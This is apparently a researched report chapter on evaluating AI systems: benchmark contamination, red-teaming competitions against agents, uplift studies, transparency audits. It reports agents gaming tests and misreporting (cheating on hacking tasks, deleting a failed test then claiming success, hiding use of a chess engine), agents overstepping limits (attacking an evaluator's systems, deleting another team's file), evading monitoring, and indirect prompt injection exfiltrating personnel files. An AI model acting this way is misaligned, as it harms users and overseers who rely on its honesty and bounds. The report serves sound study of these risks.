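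Comparisons between models from different developers are less reliable, even on the same questions. Desai and colleagues checked their rankings of three models against those from HELM, an earlier large benchmark study. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four others, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples first. Evaluators therefore have to publish their prompts and settings as well as their questions to make results repeatable. Raza and colleagues require this, and would have an independent evaluator rerun 2% of submissions.

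However, repeating a test exactly can't correct a misleading label. A fixed list of prompts also can't show how a model would respond to an attacker who keeps changing tactics, and some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

### Leaked questions and secret ones

Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in the internet text used to train language models. A model trained on the questions can recite answers it would otherwise get wrong, a problem researchers call contamination. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse, which suggests that some had seen the originals. Contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. Scores can also rise without contamination, because developers favour methods that happen to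 suit a popular test.

Raza and colleagues would discard a benchmark's result if at least 40% of its questions had appeared in the training data. Leakage below that threshold can still inflate a score considerably. Suppose 39% of the questions have leaked, and the model gets all of those right and half of the rest. It scores 69.5% instead of 50%, and moves from "adequate" to "good" in the framework's bands. The result would still count, although the benchmark would separately receive a low mark for contamination.

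Bean and colleagues recommend withholding some questions so that evaluators can compare scores on public and unseen items. In July 2026, NIST announced a related approach, the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses "exclusive data" to grade models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so scores from undisclosed data should be less inflated.

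Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from inspecting them. Desai and colleagues worked out why DecodingTrust's fairness test tracks knowledge by examining its questions, and Paramkusham found the apostrophe error by reviewing saved responses. When the data is secret, only the organisation that holds it can make such checks, unless it lets independent reviewers see the questions and responses in confidence.

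## Security: tests with an attacker

A security test needs a person or program to play the attacker, because a fixed list of questions can't adapt as an attacker would. Testers call this red-teaming. It provides most of the evidence on how well AI systems withstand deliberate attacks, as opposed to accidents, which fall under safety.

### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists traditionally divide their subject into three goals, often called the triad. Confidentiality means only authorised people can see information. Integrity means nobody can alter information, or make a system misbehave, without authorisation. Availability means authorised users have timely and reliable access.

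| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outsiders can't learn its design or internal numbers | Outsiders can't change it or steer its outputs | Users get answers when they need them |
| Training data | Outsiders can't recover private records | Outsiders can't add or alter examples | Developers can get at the data and train a working model on it |
| Agent with tools | It shows files and passwords only to people entitled to see them | It takes only actions that its user or operator has authorised | It keeps working and doesn't lock people out of their accounts |

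One attack can breach several security goals. The hidden instruction that made the agent send out personnel files breached the agent's integrity, because an outsider controlled its actions, and the company's confidentiality, because the files were disclosed.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues use the word "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" in the 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks. They explain that researchers tend to use "privacy" both for exposing people's data and for stealing details of a model. Stealing details of a company's model can therefore be called a "privacy" attack even if no personal information leaks.

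For systems that generate text or images, they add a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on harmful uses. The triad covers this case poorly, because the attacker may be an authorised user and the victim may never have used the system.

### NIST's classification of attacks

NIST published a draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November 2026 and invited comments until 18 December. It concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them, according to the announcement by NIST (2026). The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning involved and by four other features, which the 2025 edition explains in detail:

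- **Stage:** whether the attack happens while the model is being trained or after deployment.
- **Goals:** which of the properties above the attacker wants to violate.
- **Capabilities:** what the attacker controls, such as part of the training data, the model, its source code or the material it processes. Some attackers can only send it queries.
- **Knowledge:** how much the attacker knows. A "white-box" attacker knows everything about the system, a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing about its workings, and a "grey-box" attacker falls in between.

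These features differ across three kinds of attack. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of a model's training examples. In data extraction, an attacker gets a model to reveal private information from its training data or from files it can read. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the model reads, as in the attack on the personnel agent.

An attacker who poisons a model does so during training and needs some control over the data. Attackers can also plant instructions after deployment, which may require control of only one web page. A red team that only sends prompts to a finished model has therefore not tested whether someone could tamper with the next version's training data.

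### Attacker, budget and target

To interpret a security evaluation's result, a reader needs to know what the attacker could see and control, how many attempts they had, and what counted as success. For the personnel agent, the specification might be: "An attacker who can edit one web page, but can't see the agent's instructions, has 100 attempts to make it send a personnel file to an outside address."

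The result of a security test depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and how much they know about the system. An agent that withstands 100 attempts may fail on the next 1,000, and an attacker who can read its instructions may need fewer attempts. White-box tests help estimate the worst case, while black-box tests are closer to what most outsiders could do.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

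1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a system that resists 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once against an attacker who makes 100. But real attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances, or repeat an idea that the system reliably resists, which adds little danger.

### What large red-teaming exercises found

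The security company Gray Swan ran a public challenge for the UK's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make agents carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and the company awarded $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. When the researchers reused a selection of the attacks, most models carried out nearly all the target behaviours within ten attempts.

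*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later competition limited to planted instructions. In it, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The attacker controlled part of one document, message or web page, could read the conversation so far, and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took that action and didn't reveal it in its final reply to the user.

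Every model failed at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of breaking Claude Opus 4.5 and would almost certainly break Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably more secure.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, had earlier evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that these models were easier to hijack than leading US models. In the competition, however, DeepSeek V3.1 and the US model Gemini 2.5 Pro both failed at least once in every scenario each faced.

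Models do seem to be getting harder to attack. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that in 2024 skilled contestants could usually break even the most resistant chatbots within about a day. He said developers had since made their models substantially more robust, and that attacking agents takes more technical skill. Gray Swan works for several of those developers, so he has a stake in this view, but the competition offers some support for it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

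That comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro, because some of the attacks, at most 369, were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro. Those attacks are too few to explain the whole gap. The comparison doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would have done against people adapting their attacks to it. Gray Swan opened a new contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November.

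### Why one success rate misleads

An overall rate can hide large differences between tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% rate came from failures in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and no attack succeeded in the other 24. A buyer would want to know which group its own use resembles.

The attack success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants in the 2026 competition could try an attack and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dividing successes by all attempts gives 3.2%, but dividing by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8%. The 2025 paper reports an average rate of 12.7%, but its totals imply about 3.4%, so the average must use a different denominator or weighting. Comparing the 2025 paper's 12.7% with the 2026 competition's 3.2% would therefore suggest a large improvement that the data don't show.

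Attack success rates also depend on how testers chose the attacks. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.5% in live competition and 45% in the rerun, because every attack in the rerun had worked on at least one model before. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A model can therefore look secure only because the testers used weak attacks.

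Counting successful attacks isn't enough, since thousands of them may be rewordings of a few. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection to resist such attacks, then tested both copies with unfamiliar ones. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other on 11. With only 40 tasks, the difference could be partly chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups.

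### NIST's proof about guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters meant to stop a system from doing what its operator forbids. NIST's Apostol Vassilev posted the proof as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026.

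The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev treats the guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The main version assumes unlimited computing power and prompts of any length, so the operator's policy forbids infinitely many prompts. The argument then runs as follows:

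1. Choose a large number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Now write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It stops when the checker verifies the statement for some x, and outputs that x.
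3. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the whole program is much shorter than n bits.
4. If the program ever stopped, it would output a prompt that no program so short can output. So it never stops, and the checker can't verify any of these true statements.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any fixed policy, which goes further than the four steps support. The statements that the checker can't verify are about how long a program must be to produce a prompt, not whether the policy forbids that prompt. A guardrail could therefore block the prompt without verifying them. For example, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, though it would also make the system unusable.

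*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) describes the limit more precisely for guards that check a model's outputs. If the model could produce any text, a guard can block every forbidden output and nothing else if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that a program can always determine whether an output complies. If the policy isn't decidable, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

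For example, the rule "send files only to addresses on this list" is decidable because software can compare each address with the list, so the company with the personnel agent could enforce it exactly. The rule "never write a program that would delete the user's files" is undecidable, because no program can work out what every other program will do when it runs. To enforce that rule without exception, the company would have to block some harmless programs too.

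Real systems limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for these systems and points out that no organisation has the resources to test every prompt, a practical limit that matters more to a buyer than the logical one.

### Certification and monitoring

A certificate issued once can show that a system withstood the attacks tried before that date. NIST therefore recommends continual red-teaming, updates against each newly discovered attack, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have. The proof does not give attackers a method for finding one.

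The competition is better evidence for this approach than the proof. Successes against each model accumulated at a roughly steady rate, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. Dziemian and colleagues also cite research in which adaptive attackers got past defences whose reported attack success rates were 0%. But the experiment with the two collections suggests that updates help only to the extent that the attacks used to make them are varied.

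Certification is still useful when the rule is decidable and the software enforcing it doesn't change. A certificate for the model itself would need to include a date, a description of the attacker and the number of attack attempts.

### Exercises without an attacker or a pass mark

Critics object that many red-team exercises don't define the attacker or set a pass mark. If organisers simply invite people to break a model, readers can't tell whether the successful attacks required access that real attackers would lack. Without a pass mark, a developer can advertise that it red-teamed a model regardless of what the testers found.

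The 2026 competition partly addressed this objection by defining the attacker and the conditions for success, but it set no pass mark. Its attacker also knew more than most real attackers would, and participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, although the organisers hid the models' names. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in actual use.

An exercise without a pass mark can still find faults for developers to fix and compare models under similar conditions. A universal pass mark would make little sense, because a hijacked agent that recommends films does less harm than one that makes payments. For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk, which the organisation deploying the system has to set.

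Suppose the company with the personnel files expects 50 attempts a year and will accept a 5% chance that any of them succeeds. By the formula above, each attempt can have at most about a 0.1% chance of success. None of the 13 models met that standard against the competition's well-informed attacker. To show with 95% confidence that a model meets it, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes. If the company can't find such a model, it could give the agent access to fewer files or require a person to approve anything the agent sends outside the company.

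## Safety: tests of dangerous capabilities and agent behaviour

Engineers define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, which is too broad to test directly. Evaluators instead test three narrower things and call all of them safety. If a student asks a chatbot how to make a dangerous virus, a test for harmful answers checks whether the chatbot explains how, while a test for dangerous capabilities checks whether the explanation would bring the student any closer to making one. A test of propensity checks what a model tends to do when it is free to choose, such as whether it cheats on an ordinary task.

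A model can do well on one of these three and badly on another. A chatbot may refuse every question about viruses but still delete a colleague's files. Another may answer all of them yet know too little to help anyone cause harm. Published assessments often combine the three. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, covers both cyberattacks, which mainly concern capability, and strategic deception, which mainly concerns propensity.

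### Harmful answers

Tests for harmful answers measure how often a model gives help that its developer forbids. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched on 1 December 2026, includes one for chemical weapons and one for biological weapons. The testers use jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, and report the chance that a single attempt works. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, it was 5.7% and 6.2%.

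A low rate means that one such attack will probably fail, but someone who keeps trying has a better chance. The rate also doesn't show whether the answers would be useful.

### An uplift study, step by step

Capability tests measure the most a model can do, or help someone do, when testers try to get its best performance. Evidence that a model can't help with a dangerous task is more reassuring than a refusal, because someone might get around the safeguards behind the refusal.

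The simplest capability tests are sets of exam questions. By 2025, leading models were beating experts on questions about laboratory methods. But those questions don't test whether a beginner who reads the answers can carry them out. For that, researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public one in a physical biology laboratory, and describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*:

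1. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Everyone got four hours of training in using language models.
2. A statistician assigned them to groups at random. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.
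3. Both groups attempted the same five tasks, which together approximate making a virus from its genetic sequence. (The virus in the study was a harmless laboratory tool.) They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, an equipped laboratory and no instructions beyond the goals. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.
4. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from checked it against fixed criteria.
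5. The researchers compared how many people in each group completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), and so did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Dividing one rate by the other gives a measure of uplift:

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

A ratio above 1 would mean the models helped. But with only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they observed without models, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

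The partial results favour the group with models, which was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In that group, 69% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. Overall, a modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large benefit for beginners using those models seems unlikely.

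### Why the real danger could be larger or smaller

An uplift study can understate the danger. In the study by Hong and colleagues, participants could use the models only during sessions, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture to them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, perhaps because they didn't know how to get good help from them. A determined attacker might have more skill and time, and would now have better models. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case.

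It can also overstate the danger. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the work into separate tasks, simplified the DNA assembly and switched off the filters. An attacker would have to obtain everything and combine the steps, possibly with the filters on.

Another problem is keeping AI away from the comparison group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, warns that participants may see AI-written answers in search results, use a chatbot at home or hear about the task from people in the other group. Any of these could make a model look less helpful than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's computers and put the groups in separate rooms. Four of the 76 people without models later admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

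Keeping the tasks on a computer avoids the expense of a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people from outside the sciences did written tasks and 47 with technical backgrounds did coding tasks. Such a study can't measure manual skill, which was a large part of the work in Boston. Both groups in Boston rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

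*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It reports a trial run with volunteers and concludes that statistical tests make no sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. The Boston trial partly supports this view, since its records of intermediate steps were more informative than its nine successes. But a developer can't tell from description alone whether the help is large enough to require more safeguards.

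The methods for these studies are still under discussion. NIST published draft guidance on them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February.

### From test results to safeguards

Developers publish frontier safety frameworks that link test results to safeguards. A framework might set a threshold such as "the model gives a beginner meaningful help with a biological weapon", and the safeguards might include stronger filters, monitoring of users and better protection against theft of the model. In one scheme with three zones, a green model gets a routine release with monitoring, and a yellow model gets stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is red, the developer suspends its development or release until the developer has reduced the risk.

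Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most were voluntary, though some governments had begun to turn parts of them into law.

Inconclusive results are harder to handle. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to beginners. The Boston trial doesn't show that they were too cautious, since it couldn't rule out a doubling of success either. There is also no agreement on how much uplift is "meaningful", so two developers could disagree about whether the same result means a model has crossed the threshold.

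A developer can set out its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. For a language model, the main claim might be "releasing this model will not materially increase the chance that a beginner makes a dangerous virus". The developer could cite uplift studies to argue that the model can't give the necessary help, or jailbreak tests to argue that safeguards would stop it from doing so. If the concern is what an agent might do by itself, the developer could cite propensity tests.

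Reviewers then look for gaps between the evidence and the claim. For example, a trial with beginners doesn't support a claim about trained biologists, and a jailbreak test doesn't support a claim about a stolen copy of the model with its safeguards removed.

A failed attempt doesn't prove that a model can't do a task, because the model may have refused, lacked a tool or needed a better prompt. Evaluators therefore switch off filters, supply tools, allow many attempts and treat the best result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. These steps strengthen the case that a model can't do the task, but only with the tools and methods available at the time, so the developer has to repeat the tests when those improve.

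### When a model cheats on the test

Cheating creates the opposite error by making a model look more capable than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills by hiding a string of characters, called a flag, in a simulated computer system for the model to find. Each task has rules about what the model may attack. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal by a shortcut.

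Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the computer they were running on. In one case, AISI had made a setup error that made the task unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert.

In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 hacking tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so counting every pass would have overstated their ability by more than half. Detailed rules and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to.

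Earlier checks had made cheating look like a minor problem. Kouremetis notes that NIST found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. NIST had people confirm each reported case, but cautioned that its transcript-review software could have missed others.

Asking the model is not a reliable check either. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore uses another language model to flag suspicious actions, and its staff read transcripts before it publishes results. AISI believes that no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores, but that belief depends on people recognising cheating when they see it, and more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to spot.

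### Gray Swan's comparison of agents

An agent's tendency to cheat is also worth measuring, because an agent that takes forbidden shortcuts in a test may take them at work. Gray Swan tested agents based on 20 models in 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and recorded how often they cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes three kinds of behaviour that counted as cheating: tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary. The definition therefore includes overstepping one's authority as well as gaming a score. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

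| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model's developer doesn't reliably predict its rate, as Google has models in the middle of the table and at the bottom. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and the rate in its own tests, and thinks that the details of training matter more.

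A low rate is evidence that a model seldom cheats in situations like those tested. It doesn't show how serious the remaining cases are or where they occur. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the rest. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can check whether the cheating is concentrated in a few of them.

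The score may also depend on how the testers word the rules. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (2026), Hoang told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on "your ability" to play chess against a strong program. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined the phrase to mean the model's own reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five runs. Some apparent cheating may therefore be a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. This can't explain every case, since some of the models AISI tested considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

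### Who chooses the evaluator

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Developers often choose who tests their models, and an evaluator who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators amid doubts about the field's independence.

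Evaluators can reduce this problem by limiting what a funder can influence. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the Boston trial and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main outcome before the study began and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group, so they couldn't pick the measure with the most welcome result.

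Shared standards may also make it harder for a developer to seek out an easy test. In July 2026, an international network of public evaluation bodies completed its first best-practice guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Still, neither registration nor guidance gives an evaluator access to a model that its developer does not want tested.

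### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or perform below its ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could leave dangerous capabilities undetected before release. Keeping test questions private, as Gray Swan does, doesn't stop a model from recognising that a situation is artificial.

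Besides making scenarios more realistic, evaluators can examine what models do in actual use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then announced that it had converted the tests. These rates can't be compared with Gray Swan's because the tasks and definitions differ, but the study shows that such behaviour also occurs outside artificial scenarios.

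### Harm that a test of one model can miss

Weidinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that testing a model alone is not enough, because harm depends on who uses a system, for what purpose and in what setting. They proposed evaluating at three levels: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society and institutions. Most evaluations at the time covered only the first level. Uplift studies now cover the second, but a trial with 153 volunteers can't show what happens when millions of people, or thousands of agents, use the same model.

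Agents can behave very differently in groups than they do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that chose a model for its low cheating rate could therefore see much more cheating when several copies work on the same project.

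## Transparency: audits of what developers disclose

When the résumé screener rejects an applicant, she may want to know that a program scored her and why her score was low. A researcher investigating the screener needs documents about its training data and tests, and permission to run new tests on it. A regulator may want those documents and the employer's records of whom it rejected. Because these people need different things, a company can be open with one and tell another almost nothing.

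*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) adds investors, who want to know about financial risks, and civil society groups, who want to know how a company affects people. Some readers care about the model, and others about the finished product or the company behind it. Benchmark scores, for example, may help researchers and customers but are unlikely to mean much to investors.

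### Why a good explanation may be untrue

Disclosure means making facts about a system available, such as what data a developer used to train it, while an explanation gives the reason for a particular output. Language models can write their own explanations, but a convincing one may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text is not enough to explain the answer. An explanation is faithful if it identifies the factors that caused the answer and how they led to it. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. If someone adds a false hint that the perimeter is 32 cm, and the model switches to 32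 without mentioning the hint, its written steps leave out the real cause of its new answer.

In one experiment, researchers put an answer in the prompt and checked how often models' output mentioned it when they had used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Other researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation while it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with a kind of memorised table for adding numbers of roughly that size. When they asked how it had found the answer, its reply described only the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

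*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that people judge a chain of thought by whether the answer is right, and that a model can get the answer right without accurately describing its own processing.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests with hints may make models look less faithful than they are. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites research in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to do the task. A model can copy a hint without writing anything down, but it may not be able to do a long calculation that way. Since a model can also score a résumé without written steps, a recruiter has little reason to trust the explanation that comes with the score.

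Many researchers trust chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that mentioned chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, the method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning being faithful. They recommend that anyone who presents a chain of thought as an explanation test its faithfulness and report the result.

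### How a disclosure audit works

Disclosure is easier to audit than explanation. The auditor writes a list of questions, looks for each developer's answers and counts them. The best-known such audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University has published since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model on which people can build many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition.

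The index has 100 questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the developer releases it. The other 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the developer enforces its rules.

The researchers asked 23 companies to answer every question about their most important model, and seven did. For six others, the researchers searched public sources and used an AI agent to find material they might have missed. Two researchers scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion.

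Each company then had a week to make an initial response to its scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to 18.9 answers, and their scores rose by about 10 points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the process. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, mainly because they could include facts that the researchers could not have found.

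### What companies leave out

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The other ten companies averaged only about 30, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. These are the topics with the lowest average scores:

| Topic | Average score | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
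| Properties of the training data | 15% | Eight of the 13 companies earned no points |
| Usage data | 25% | No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its model |
| Computing power | 26% | Ten companies gave none of the key facts about environmental impact |
| Impact after release | 29% | Four companies earned no points |
| How the developer acquired data | 31% | Only IBM named its sources of licensed data |
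| Risks | 32% | Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results on release |

Companies were more open about their rules for users. All 13 published their terms of use and listed which uses they allow and prohibit. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, but only two provided the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell how much that overlap inflated the scores.

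Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that companies see computing power as a competitive advantage. But IBM earned every point for disclosing what goes into a model, so these pressures don't make disclosure impossible.

### Did transparency really collapse?

The fall from 58 to about 41 overstates the decline. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 55 were new and the rest were revised. Some also became stricter. Earlier editions might give a point for saying that a language model could do "text generation", whereas the new one requires a list of the capabilities the developer specifically trained for.

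The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by about 6 points. Seven scored lower, including Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18. The other two, IBM and Writer, rose sharply.

The earlier rise from 37 to 58 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers scored only public information in 2023 but asked companies to submit reports in 2024. In these reports, companies publicly disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

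The best evidence of a real decline in transparency is that some companies stopped disclosing specific information. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that provided its computing power. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. These cases are too few to measure how much the industry as a whole changed.

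Since 2025, a developer can earn a point without disclosing information, such as the energy its cloud provider used, if it says it doesn't have that information and names the company that does.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers publish much of this information in model cards and system cards. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as a standard way to document a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. A system card covers the wider system, including safeguards outside the model, although developers don't always use the terms this way.

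*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that more than 90% covered technical topics, but topics critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found ample information about what agents could do but much less about safety.

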